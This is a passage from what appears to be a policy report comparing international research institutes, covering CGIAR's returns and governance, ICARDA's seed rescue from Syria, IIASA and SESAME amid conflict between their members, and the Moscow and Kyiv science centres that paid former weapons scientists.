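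Next they added up the benefits of nine very successful projects, all involving improved crop varieties, and got $1,783 billion for 1966 to 2020. They credited CGIAR with a quarter of this and national partners and others with the rest. CGIAR's entire costs from 1960 to 2010 came to $59.7 billion, so the ratio is

0.25 × 1,783 ÷ 59.7 ≈ 7.5.

The ratio of benefits to costs is 10 if only the costs of the centres that did this work are counted. CGIAR's quarter share of the benefits is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because CGIAR needed a share of little more than 3 per cent to break even.

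The last method used total factor productivity, the part of farm output that growth in land, labour and other inputs can't explain. Crediting public research with half the value of this productivity growth in developing countries gives a ratio of around 10 for CGIAR and its national partners combined.

One reason for caution is that the Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, which commissioned the study, calls itself an advocacy organisation in its foreword to *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020). Another is that evaluators may prefer to study successes, which would raise the median in the first method. The second method deals with this objection fairly well, because it charges the whole network's costs against only nine projects. The economists later published the same ratio in an academic journal article, *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (2022).

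According to IRRI's *New report* (2024), a separate study in the journal World Development estimated the gains from CGIAR-related crop technologies at $1,334 billion between 1961 and 2020, or about $47 billion a year. But new varieties also lower food prices, so farmers who can't or won't adopt them may lose income, according to CGIAR's *New report*.

These results strongly support agricultural research but give less support to doing it internationally, because the benefit-cost ratios for CGIAR and for national programmes are statistically indistinguishable. Alston and colleagues reply that the two kinds of research complement each other, since international centres are better placed to develop varieties that suit many countries, and that most of the successes were joint work. This is plausible, especially for countries too poor to do much research of their own, but the ratios can't confirm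 it.

### Moving a gene bank out of Syria

ICARDA, the CGIAR centre for farming in dry regions, had its headquarters at Tel Hadya, about 20 miles south of Aleppo. Its gene bank held around 150,000 samples of cereals, food and feed crops from more than 100 countries, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*. Solh (2016) recalled in *How We Saved Climate-Smart Seeds from the Conflict in Syria* that the Syrian war reached the station in 2012, after nearly 40 years of research there.

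ICARDA had already begun to send duplicates in 2008 to the Svalbard vault, which Norway established on an Arctic archipelago so that gene banks could store spare copies. Staff in Syria prepared and shipped another 14,363 samples between 2012 and 2014, according to New Lines Magazine's *From Syria to Lebanon, Saving the Seeds That Could Save Humanity*, and had to shut down in January 2014. By the end of that year, the vault held 116,476 samples from Syria, which ICARDA gives as 80 per cent of the collection. Staff had sent a further 13,939 to Turkey's national gene bank, according to the Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard*.

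A stored sample contains too few seeds to supply breeders for long, so ICARDA had to sow the duplicates and harvest new seed. It withdrew about 38,000 samples from Svalbard in 2015, 54,000 in 2017 and the last 24,049 in September 2019. About 80,000 samples went to Morocco, including most of the wheat and barley, and 36,000 to Lebanon, including most of the forage plants. By October 2019, ICARDA had sent 71,229 new samples back to the vault. No other gene bank had yet needed to withdraw its seeds, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*.

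A host-country agreement can bar officials such as tax inspectors from a gene bank, but it cannot stop an armed group. ICARDA recovered because its staff had already stored copies of its collection in a country not involved in the war, and because it could move to Lebanon. Mariana Yazbek of ICARDA told New Lines Magazine that Lebanon was the only fathomable choice because the centre already had agreements with its government.

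The rescue saved the seeds but not the research station. A fifth of the collection had no duplicate in Svalbard, though some of that fifth was safe elsewhere. Getting all the duplicates out of the vault took four years, from September 2015 to September 2019. The war had little direct effect on the other centres, which had their own hosts, staff and collections.

### The attempt to merge the centres

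In November 2019 CGIAR's System Council, which includes its funders, approved a reform called One CGIAR. It was supposed to give the network a common strategy, more pooled money and a single board that would in effect govern every centre. Members of CGIAR's central board were to take two thirds of the seats on each centre's board, and later the rest.

Critics saw this as a takeover by the donors. The opinion article *‘One CGIAR’ with Two Tiers of Influence* (Global Issues, 2020) argued that the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the American and British governments were pushing fifteen independent centres into one legal entity. It said the process was coercive, because the funders had promised a bigger budget if the merger went through, and that the merger had little real support in poorer countries.

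The centres also had a legal objection. Some host governments insisted that they had signed their agreements with an autonomous institution, and a centre under outside control might no longer qualify for what they had granted it. One director-general told Morrow Sodali's reviewers that a host could take back its land and tax breaks, and that "it takes only one signature from the Minister and it ends".

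The two sides compromised by letting the central board's members have up to two thirds of the votes on each centre's board. This worked badly because seven people now had to sit on twelve boards. CGIAR had hired them for 30 days a year, but one reported working 120, mostly on the affairs of individual centres. Centres cut their board meetings from two or three days to two or three hours, twice a year, and some boards could not make decisions because too few of the seven attended.

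The seven also had divided loyalties, because they represented the whole network but had a legal duty to put a centre first when they sat on its board. They rarely used their majority, so the reform weakened the centres' boards without giving the network much control over them. Of the 145 people who answered the reviewers' survey in 2023, 57 per cent considered the arrangement unfit for purpose.

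The promised pooled funding also grew more slowly than CGIAR had expected. It had wanted funders to put at least half of their contributions into a common pool by 2022, but the centres continued to rely on their own deals with donors. Some parts of the reform worked. Most people the reviewers interviewed valued a new audit committee that served all the boards, and three centres shared a finance chief. Neither change required a centre to give up its legal independence.

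Twelve centres signed an integration agreement in February 2023. According to CGIAR's *Approach with respect to non-IFA Centers* (2023), the two forestry centres, CIFOR and ICRAF, and the dryland crops institute ICRISAT had not signed by that May. ICRISAT signed in October. By then nobody was trying to create a single legal body. CGIAR's *Terms of Reference ICI Forum* (2024) states that the partnership "is not a merger" and that each centre's board owes its legal duties to that centre.

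Host countries sometimes support mergers. CIFOR and ICRAF combined their operations with the support of their hosts, Indonesia and Kenya, according to a cooperation agreement (CIFOR-ICRAF and the Integrated Partnership, 2024). It is much easier to merge two centres that do related work and have willing host governments than fifteen centres whose hosts feel they have not been consulted.

In June 2026 the System Council unanimously adopted almost the opposite structure. The chairs of the centres' boards now sit on the central board, and the council expects them to act in the shared interest, according to CGIAR's *SC24 Chair’s Summary* (2026). The council still had to encourage the former CIFOR-ICRAF, now called the Landscape Alliance, to take its seat. The change at least removes the objection about host agreements, because each centre again has its own board.

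### The American cuts of 2025

Until 2025 the US Agency for International Development spent about $150 million a year on agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres. The Trump administration froze this spending early that year and then dismantled the agency (Pulitzer Center, *For the World’s Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts*, 2026). The agency had supported CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre near Mexico City, which has about 1,300 affiliated employees and keeps more than 150,000 types of seed. Its director, Bram Govaerts, said the American withdrawal had left a $60 million gap in its budget.

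Chinese scientists, companies and officials then began to visit CIMMYT more often. Mexican officials worried publicly that China might ask it to move closer to China in return for money. In November 2025 the US State Department warned Congress that such a move would give China access to valuable data, and promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. Rivalry with China thus led the US to restore about half of the money it had taken away. But this was a one-off payment, and Francisco Bencosme, who used to run the aid agency's China policy, pointed out that the fund was never meant for food security.

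The network as a whole seems to have coped better than CIMMYT's figures suggest. In a presentation on its finances, CGIAR reported that it had delivered 91 per cent of its planned work for 2025 despite a budget shortfall, and that funding had risen again in 2026. Norway promised 264 million kroner for 2026 to 2028 and Switzerland $15.5 million for 2025, according to CGIAR's *Chair’s Summary, SC23* (2025). Other donors had less to give, since the OECD expected total development aid to fall by 9 to 17 per cent in 2025, according to SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships*.

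The United States may also resume its funding. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill with $175 million for agricultural research. But even a brief interruption can do damage that nobody notices for years, because new crop varieties take so long to develop. Philip Pardey, one of the economists behind the benefit-cost study, said that cuts made now would determine farm productivity in the 2030s and 2040s. Politicians who make such cuts are therefore unlikely to be in office when the effects appear.

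The United States kept its vote despite the cuts. Meghan Hanson, who heads the State Department's food security office, represented it at the System Council's June 2026 meeting in Türkiye, and Chinese officials took part online as members of the East Asian and Pacific delegation. The two governments could sit on the same council while competing for influence over one of its centres, partly because a seat commits a government to little.

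### One legal body or many

EMBL's members could respond jointly to a similar loss. If a large contributor left, the Council would have to adjust the scale of contributions, and it could spread the remaining money over all six sites. CGIAR's common pool partly spreads losses across centres in this way, but a centre that loses its own grants has no claim on another centre's budget.

A single body is also harder for an outside power to win over. EMBL needs a unanimous vote of its members to establish formal cooperation with a non-member state, so Spain could not attract a Chinese partner to Barcelona against Germany's wishes. CIMMYT's board could consider an offer from Beijing on its own. Mexico and the United States could object, and the American government could offer money of its own, but neither country had a veto like each EMBL member's.

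Separate bodies have an advantage in a dispute with a host country. CGIAR's hosts are mostly not its main funders, so a quarrel with one of them usually endangers only one centre and little of the network's money. Britain, by contrast, hosts EMBL's databases and is one of its larger contributors. If Britain left EMBL after a dispute, the laboratory would have to move the databases, and every site would lose British money. The data would be much easier to copy than ICARDA's seeds, but EMBL would still need computers, premises and several hundred specialists willing to move.

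Host governments also seem to feel more attached to a centre of their own. That loyalty brought CGIAR land, buildings and tax relief for decades, but it later helped to defeat the merger. EMBL avoided this fight because its members created a single organisation first and then opened sites under it. Founders who expect to need a common budget would be wise to do the same, because once a dozen governments have each made an agreement with a separate institution, each has something to lose from a merger.

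## IIASA and SESAME: institutes whose members were in conflict

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) and SESAME were founded partly to improve relations between their members. By contrast, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and CGIAR exist to do research, and any such effect is incidental. IIASA, founded near Vienna in 1972, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. SESAME, an X-ray laboratory in Jordan, has Israel, Iran and the Palestinian Authority among its members. IIASA and SESAME both still exist, but each has lost money and, at times, scientists because of disputes between governments.

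### Why IIASA's members were academies

The idea of an East-West institute came from Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1966. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes it as one of several attempts to build ties with the Soviet bloc, which also included looser export controls. The institute would study problems that all industrial countries shared, such as pollution, traffic and managing large enterprises. It would use systems analysis, which means building mathematical models of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another.

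The main obstacle was East Germany's participation. The Soviet Union wanted to raise its ally's international standing, but neither the United States nor West Germany recognised East Germany as a state. In June 1968 the Soviet, Polish and East German participants stayed away from a planning meeting in England. The chief Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, later attributed their absence to the dispute over East German participation. The invasion of Czechoslovakia two months later had no visible effect on the talks.

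The negotiators agreed to make the institute formally non-governmental. Its members were academies of sciences and similar bodies from twelve countries, five of them in the Soviet bloc, and the governments behind them provided money and political support. The non-governmental status also helped decide the institute's location. Austria offered relief from taxes and customs duties. France could match the offer only through an intergovernmental agreement, which the United States and West Germany refused to sign because East Germany would have a seat. Austria's site at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, was also cheaper.

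The members signed the charter in London in October 1972. Less than three months later, the two German states recognised each other. According to two of the Soviet founders, Chancellor Willy Brandt afterwards told Harold Wilson that he would also have accepted an intergovernmental institute. The problem the founders had solved soon disappeared, but their solution mattered for a different reason in the 1980s.

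### How the superpowers shared control

IIASA's first director was an American, Howard Raiffa of Harvard, and the first chairman of its Council was a Soviet official, Gvishiani, deputy head of the state committee for science and son-in-law of Premier Alexei Kosygin. The members agreed that each superpower would pay a third of a $3 million budget and the others would split the rest equally. A 1971 draft of the charter required three quarters of the founding members to support a Council decision, so five Soviet-bloc members out of twelve could block any decision, as could the Western members. In practice the Council decided nearly everything by consensus.

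The hardest arguments were about staff. The Soviet side wanted national quotas and a say in who was hired from each country, while Western negotiators wanted the director to decide. The charter followed the Western position, but at first Raiffa had to choose Soviet researchers from a list that Moscow provided. If he rejected everyone on it, Moscow could offer more names. By the end of his three-year term, he no longer had to use a list. He gave all researchers fixed-term contracts, partly because he could not judge which Eastern candidates would do well.

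The two sides also wanted different research. Soviet negotiators preferred work on methods, which seemed politically safe, and Western ones insisted on practical applications. Raiffa set up a methods group and several applied projects, choosing long-range problems for the projects because he expected governments to interfere less with them. Even so, in 1974 the Council rejected a summer exercise on the international negotiations over the law of the sea as too political.

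Some of the controls were simply a nuisance. Raiffa's Soviet deputy had to countersign every cheque but was often in Moscow, so the Ford Foundation gave the director a separate fund that he could spend at once. Gvishiani removed another possible burden at the first Council meeting by announcing that English would be the only official language. When a Soviet member began to speak in Russian, Gvishiani interrupted him after one sentence.

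Both governments worried about spies. IIASA did no confidential research, and Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office, so there was little to steal. This policy was sensible for an institute that modelled pollution and forests but, like CERN's duty to publish, it would not suit one that tests frontier AI models.

### What the institute produced

IIASA recruited well from the beginning, and its early researchers included George Dantzig and Tjalling Koopmans, two of the founders of mathematical optimisation. One early success was a study of spruce budworm, an insect that destroys North American forests. A large energy programme followed. In 1981 the American demographer James Vaupel met the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin at the institute. They wrote at least thirteen papers there on populations whose members face different risks, and continued to work together after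 they left.

IIASA had its clearest influence on policy through its work on acid rain. Sulphur from one country's power stations falls as acid on another's forests, so no government can solve the problem alone. IIASA's RAINS model estimated how much each European country's emissions contributed to damage in other countries and what it would cost to cut them. Governments used these estimates to negotiate the 1994 sulphur protocol, which set a different limit for each country. By then the Council had dropped its early caution and was supporting research connected with negotiations on climate and population. Climate scenarios now commonly use IIASA's population projections, which divide each country's people by age, sex and education.

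McDonald reports that outside reviewers found both good and weak projects at IIASA but consistently recommended further support. He worked at the institute, but his account also includes its disappointments. For example, most of the national member organisations did little to spread the results in their own countries or to raise money, which became a serious weakness when the US government turned against the institute.

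### The American withdrawal of 1982

Ronald Reagan's administration replaced bridge-building with pressure on the Soviet Union. In 1981 it proposed to halve the international budget of the National Science Foundation, which paid for American membership, and the foundation chose to stop funding IIASA. The foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), a memorandum from its director to the Secretary of State, gives the reason as "budget stringencies and other priorities". But it also mentions a classified memorandum about the withdrawal from a Dr Allen, presumably Richard Allen, then Reagan's national security adviser. Security officials were evidently discussing withdrawal while the foundation was attributing it to money.

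The same year, a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, but resigned immediately and went home.

Congress restored the funding for 1982, but the administration removed it from the next budget and added national security to its reasons. Congress left the judgement about security to the President, though it doubted that the evidence supported him. The National Academy of Sciences, the American member, reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser told the Academy that the decision was final, citing "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and martial law in Poland. A memorandum by the National Security Council (1982) records that on the same day Reagan signed a reply to Bruno Kreisky, the chancellor of Austria, reaffirming the withdrawal.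 Austria, the host country, could protest but had no legal means to hold the United States to its commitment.

The spying allegations remain disputed, even among people who have seen the classified record, who disagree about whether it justifies the withdrawal or embarrasses American intelligence. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote about the affair at the time, called the charge "laughable" because IIASA worked on subjects such as acid rain. This is a good answer to the claim that Soviet agents were stealing IIASA's research, but a weaker one to the accusation against Belozerov, because a post near Vienna could also serve as cover for spying on something else.

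Because IIASA's members were academies, the American government could withdraw its support without ending American membership. Former directors and other supporters looked for a new sponsor, and on 1 January 1983 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took over the seat. It raised $1.15 million for that year, 57 per cent of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before.

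The Soviet Union nearly left as well. Its leaders had decided to withdraw because they saw no reason to pay when the United States did not, but Gvishiani organised a campaign inside the Communist Party that persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, to reverse the decision. Britain did leave, and Meadows writes that Reagan talked Margaret Thatcher into it. The Royal Society, which held the British seat, cited the American withdrawal and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan, but later retracted the second reason. A British engineering body was willing to replace the Royal Society but could not find the money.

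American payments remained low and unpredictable for years. From 1984 the government would consider funding individual projects, but security checks made each review take more than a year. Other members saw that the Americans were paying less and choosing their favourite projects, and wanted to do the same. In 1987 the Council formally changed the contributions to match what members were paying. President George H. W. Bush decided to support membership again at the end of 1989, when Washington's fear of the Soviet Union was fading. Full government funding returned in 1992, and the National Academies took back the seat in 2003, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

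IIASA's non-governmental status therefore protected American membership much better than American funding. Having many members probably also helped the institute. The National Academy of Sciences had suspended its direct exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1980, as Nature reported in *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*, but it stayed in IIASA until the White House pressured it to leave. McDonald thinks an institute with only the two superpowers as members would have been much less likely to survive the 1980s.

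### Russia and Ukraine in the same institute

The Soviet academy's successor, the Russian Academy of Sciences, belongs to IIASA, as does Ukraine's academy, which joined in 1994. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, IIASA's director-general signed a letter in *Nature* arguing that cutting scientific ties with Russia was a mistake, according to IIASA's *Pleas for peace*. ALLEA, the European federation of academies, took the opposite view. It had suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies by 4 March 2022, according to Academia Europaea's *ALLEA suspends the Russian and Belorussian Academies* (2022).

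IIASA has evidently kept both Ukraine and Russia as members. In 2024 it celebrated thirty years of Ukrainian membership and joint work on forests, farming, water and energy (IIASA (2024)). Its page on Russia still gives the Russian academy as the national member, although the latest news there is from November 2023. An undated IIASA profile of Russian involvement lists 31 staff members from Russia and a Russian academician on the Council. It is less clear how much money and new research Russia still contributes.

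ALLEA's decision shows that an organisation of academies can exclude a country quickly when its other members want to. IIASA's non-governmental status let it stay out of the sanctions policy of its members' governments, but its leaders also had to want to keep Russia.

### A second-hand accelerator for the Middle East

SESAME is a synchrotron light source, a machine in which magnets steer electrons around a ring at nearly the speed of light. As their paths bend, the electrons give off intense X-rays and infrared light, which instruments called beamlines use to study materials such as battery parts and old bones. Unlike IIASA, SESAME is an intergovernmental organisation. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye.

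Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025) give the fullest account of the laboratory's history in *SESAME*. Two of the three work for SESAME or lead its Council, and the third works for CERN. The project grew partly out of a conversation at CERN between the Italian physicist Sergio Fubini and his Israeli colleague Eliezer Rabinovici, who wondered whether a shared laboratory could do for the Middle East what CERN had done for Europe after 1945. In 1997 Germany was about to scrap BESSY I, a synchrotron in Berlin, and agreed to give it away if somebody else paid to dismantle and move it.

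A meeting at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris set up an interim council for SESAME in 1999. UNESCO's executive board approved the project in 2002, and SESAME came into existence in April 2004, when enough states had joined. UNESCO holds SESAME's statutes but doesn't run the laboratory.

Jordan beat five other countries to host SESAME, partly because it had diplomatic relations with all the other founding members, according to GeekWire. Personal connections helped too. Herwig Schopper, who led the interim council, could not get a meeting with a senior enough official in Amman until a former student invited him to dinner with a minister and a prince. The next day he saw King Abdullah II and left with a written agreement. Jordan provided the land and paid for the building, and the king guaranteed access for scientists from the member states, according to Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific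 beacon in the Middle East* (2017).

SESAME's council soon decided that BESSY I was too weak to be the main machine. Its parts now give the electrons their first acceleration before they enter a new ring 133 metres in circumference. Snow brought down the building's roof in December 2013, so in 2014 engineers had to run the first accelerator stages in the open air, taking plastic sheets off the equipment before each start. The laboratory opened in May 2017 and received its first users in July 2018. Since 2019 a solar plant, paid for with European Union money that Jordan passed on, has supplied all the laboratory's electricity.

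By early 2025, scientists from 45 countries had submitted 1,038 proposals for experiments at SESAME, which had counted 133 published papers. Petra, Jordan's state news agency, reported that by November there were 1,158 proposals and 157 papers, and that six beamlines were running. That is a little over twenty papers a year since the first users arrived, a modest but growing number. Researchers have used SESAME to measure copper in ancient teeth, test cheaper catalysts for fuel cells and identify iron pollution near a Jordanian steel factory.

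SESAME's main scientific advantage is access. Serdar Altın, a Turkish physicist interviewed in Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024), said its technology was less advanced than that of a similar French laboratory, but it was much easier to get time there. Reviewers approve 50 to 60 per cent of proposals.

### Sanctions, killings and war

In 2010 bombs in Tehran killed two Iranian scientists who had worked with SESAME, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari. Iran blamed Israel. The attackers were more likely targeting Iran's nuclear programme than SESAME. The killings could easily have ended Iranian involvement, but Iran stayed, and in March 2012 it joined Israel, Jordan and Türkiye in promising $5 million each towards building the new ring.

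The other three paid, but Iran had still not been able to by 2025. Sanctions have also stopped it from paying its regular dues, and SESAME has "suffered seriously" as a result, according to *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (2026), an opinion article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The joint promise still encouraged the European Union to provide €5 million for magnets and Italy to provide €1 million for other parts. These donations allowed SESAME to finish the ring without Iran's share. An institute in a poorer region with fewer supporters would probably have had to stop.

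SESAME is close enough to the West Bank for a day trip, but borders and customs make the journey much harder for Palestinian scientists. According to DW's *Rocky science and diplomacy in the Middle East*, no Palestinian proposal had won beam time when its reporters visited, and poor university equipment made it hard to prepare strong applications. Users from Palestine have since joined colleagues from Jordan, Türkiye, Italy and Switzerland in a study of ancient glass, according to a collection of SESAME news headed *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026).

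The wars since October 2023 have kept other people away. Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, had planned his fourth visit for 8 October 2023 and cancelled it after the Hamas attack the day before. A year later he told Horizons that he would hesitate to go and doubted he could persuade his students to. Nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt declined to give the magazine their views publicly. Altın, by contrast, visited twice in 2023 and once in 2024, and thought funding was a bigger problem for science in the region than politics.

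In 2026 the fighting reached Jordan, SESAME's host country. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and a ceasefire agreed in June collapsed on 8 July, according to Al-Jnaidi and Sio (2026), in *Jordan rejects Iranian attacks, denies hosting US military bases*. The next day Jordan reported that Iran had fired ten ballistic missiles at the Azraq military base in the east of the country. Jordanian airspace stayed open, according to Arab News' *Jordan says airspace remains open, flights unchanged after Iranian attacks* (2026). Jordan said it was not a party to the conflict, but by 17 July it was shooting down Iranian missiles. Iran, a SESAME member, was attacking targets in the host country while at war with Israel, another member.

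SESAME was still functioning that July, according to The National. Its Council had met in May at the European Synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble. ESRF's report of the meeting (2026) lists both Iran and Israel as current members but does not name the delegations that came. The war may not have been the reason for meeting in France, since the Council had also met abroad in 2023, in Barcelona. On 28 October 2026 SESAME hosted a conference on research in conflict zones, with speakers from a Palestinian university, according to Wattan News Agency's *من مركز SESAME* (2026).

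Membership has been the most stable part of the arrangement, though Pakistan has said that it is inclined to leave. The Council approved Iraq for associate membership in 2023, but Iraq does not seem to have completed the process, as the Jordanian news site Khaberni describes Germany, which joined in September 2026, as the first associate member. Iran's continued membership is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of commitment, because Iran gives up little by staying while sanctions prevent it from paying for its seat. It is unclear how many Israelis and Iranians have worked at SESAME since the war began.

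### Whether joint science improves relations

The institutes make strong claims about their political benefits. IIASA says that scientific cooperation during the Cold War helped prepare the way for the Helsinki Accords, the 1975 agreement between East and West on borders and human rights. At a meeting on scientific cooperation in Jordan, a speaker quoted by Petra called such cooperation "an effective tool for reducing tensions". Institute leaders have good reason to say this, because governments fund institutes to improve relations between countries as well as to do research. Governments' private motives can also differ from their stated ones. When IIASA opened, American officials admitted to the New York Times that they hoped it would eventually help to liberalise the communist countries, which is not how they had presented it to Moscow.

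There is decent evidence that individuals get on. Researchers at IIASA became friends, and a few married. Gorfman shared a guest house at SESAME with an Iranian and enjoys working with an Egyptian scientist there. The National has a story about Pakistani technicians at CERN who did not want to work with Israelis but decided after a few weeks that the Israelis were "nice guys".

These anecdotes are about people who agreed to go, and they leave out those who refuse. On Palestinian campuses, DW's reporters kept hearing "No collaboration under occupation". Contact can also confirm a bad opinion. Some Westerners at IIASA saw how the Soviet system treated its people and concluded that it was even worse than they had thought. A convincing test would compare participants' attitudes before and after a stay with those of similar scientists who never went, but the evidence for both institutes consists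 of recollections.

The contacts that do occur might have happened without SESAME. Gorfman has worked with Iranians for years, and he meets people from all over the world at laboratories in France, Germany and Italy. He called SESAME "just a drop in the ocean" for peace, and noticed that visitors see little of the staff, most of whom take the bus back to Amman at 4 p.m.

Evidence of an effect on governments is weaker still. McDonald, who considers IIASA a success, found "little evidence" that what individuals learned there systematically reached policymakers in any member country. Lausi and colleagues call SESAME a beacon of hope but concede that its aim of bringing countries together "remains elusive". Both admissions deserve some weight because they come from people with an interest in saying the opposite.

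The institutes seem to have had far less effect on politics than politics had on them. A friendly summit between Johnson and Kosygin in 1967 helped the IIASA negotiations. American support collapsed when US-Soviet relations did, and returned only as the Cold War was ending. Rabinovici (2023) recalls in *From dreams to beams* that SESAME began in a similar period of optimism, after the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. The laboratory opened long after that optimism had gone, and three decades of meetings have not prevented war between its members.

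The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that a joint institute can give governments something useful when they already want to negotiate, as IIASA's acid rain model did, and can keep working relationships available until political conditions improve. In 1989, when the Bush administration wanted international centres for research on climate change, it could consider adapting IIASA instead of founding a new one in Europe. It had this option because private donors and a Soviet chairman had kept the institute going through seven years without White House support.

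## The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv: what happens when the host or the main funder leaves

Austria and Jordan have never asked IIASA or SESAME to leave, but the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), an intergovernmental organisation in Moscow, had to move to Kazakhstan in 2015 after Russia withdrew from it. Its sister organisation, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), still has its headquarters in Kyiv despite the Russian invasion, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, for years its main funder, to withdraw from it.

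Both centres tried to reduce a security risk by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked in its weapons institutes. Many then lost much of their pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists.

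### From a proposal to a bank account

In February 1992 US Secretary of State James Baker visited a nuclear weapons laboratory in a closed Russian city. Its scientific director gave him a list of products the staff could make with investment, such as artificial diamonds. Three days later Baker and President Yeltsin announced the Moscow centre, as the journalist David Hoffman, who covered the trip, recalled in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010).

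The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities signed the founding treaty that November. The Russian parliament was not prepared to ratify it, so the parties agreed to apply the treaty provisionally until parliament did, under a protocol that National Academies Press reprinted as *Protocol on the Provisional Application of the Agreement*. Provisional application began on 2 March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, and Russia never ratified the treaty. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine founded the Kyiv centre under a separate agreement in 1993, and the European Union joined it in 1998.

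Both centres paid for projects at the institutes where the scientists already worked, rather than doing research in laboratories of their own. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the process. A team submitted a proposal to its own government, which had to approve it and certify the scientists' weapons expertise. The centre then sent the proposal to the funders. The US State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year for scientific merit, conflicts with American policy and possible military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They preferred teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists. Before one board meeting in 2001, the Americans considered 148 proposals, found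 92 acceptable and had money for 31.

The treaty, reproduced in full in National Academies Press' *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center*, gave the host and the funders separate vetoes over projects. Each project needed written consent from the state where the work would take place, and then the funders on the board had to approve it by consensus. Russia could therefore keep an institute out of the programme. Four biological weapons institutes under its Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the programme did not reach some of the scientists who most worried the US government.

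The centres paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior weapons scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The scientists' institutes got no more than 10 per cent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating. Because of the tax exemption, the US Energy Department also sent payments for one of its own programmes through the centres.

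In return, the treaty let the centre inspect the work, materials and records of each project on site, and the host had to agree to this when it approved the project. The centres' staff, most of them Russians and Ukrainians, visited every project at least once, interviewed scientists in confidence and checked their time sheets. American defence auditors carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. The worst offence that officials in Kyiv could recall was by a scientist who claimed pay for days he spent in hospital and then returned the money.

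The right to inspect had practical limits. Institutes received 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, enough time to hide problems, and auditors could see only what belonged to a project. Auditors also needed visas, and according to a White House budget review, audits in Uzbekistan fell through in the mid-2000s because the government did not help them get visas. Even so, it was unusual for a government to let foreigners inspect work inside its weapons institutes. An organisation that tested AI models on their developers' premises would need a similar right of entry.

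### Whether the scientists left weapons work

Hoffman reported that by the end of 2009 the Moscow centre had allocated $836 million and given grants to 73,152 people, including junior scientists and technicians. Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first director, put the number of former weapons scientists at more than 30,000 and total international contributions at more than $1 billion. The smaller Kyiv centre has allocated over $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

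Some recipients found civilian uses for their skills. Victor Vyshinsky's team in Moscow had tested cruise missiles in wind tunnels. It tried and failed to sell a way of drying timber, then a method for predicting floods. The centre eventually paid the team to study the turbulence that aircraft leave behind at civilian airports.

But most recipients worked on their projects only part-time. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on them. The project agreements did not stop them from doing other research for their institutes, which in Russia could include work on nuclear weapons. Nobody tracked what the scientists did with the rest of the year. The centres therefore can't show that their recipients left weapons work, and many probably continued it.

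A fairer test is whether the grants discouraged scientists from selling their skills abroad, the danger that had worried the funders. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, reports that 12 per cent of those who had received a Western grant would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to work in those countries than scientists who had only Russian grants.

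This is the best evidence that the grants worked, but it has several weaknesses. Scientists who win Western grants may already have better prospects and less reason to work in Iran. The survey asked what people would consider doing, and it covered Western grants in general. The State Department's own science centre programme paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

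Critics argued that the money kept weapons institutes running. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that more than half of the about 6,450 scientists paid under the Energy Department's separate programme had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The Energy Department chose those projects, so the finding does not apply directly to the centres' own grants, which went mainly to teams with many senior weapons scientists. But the centres' grants also supplemented salaries at institutes that still did military work. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought this support probably undid whatever good the Moscow centre had achieved, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*.

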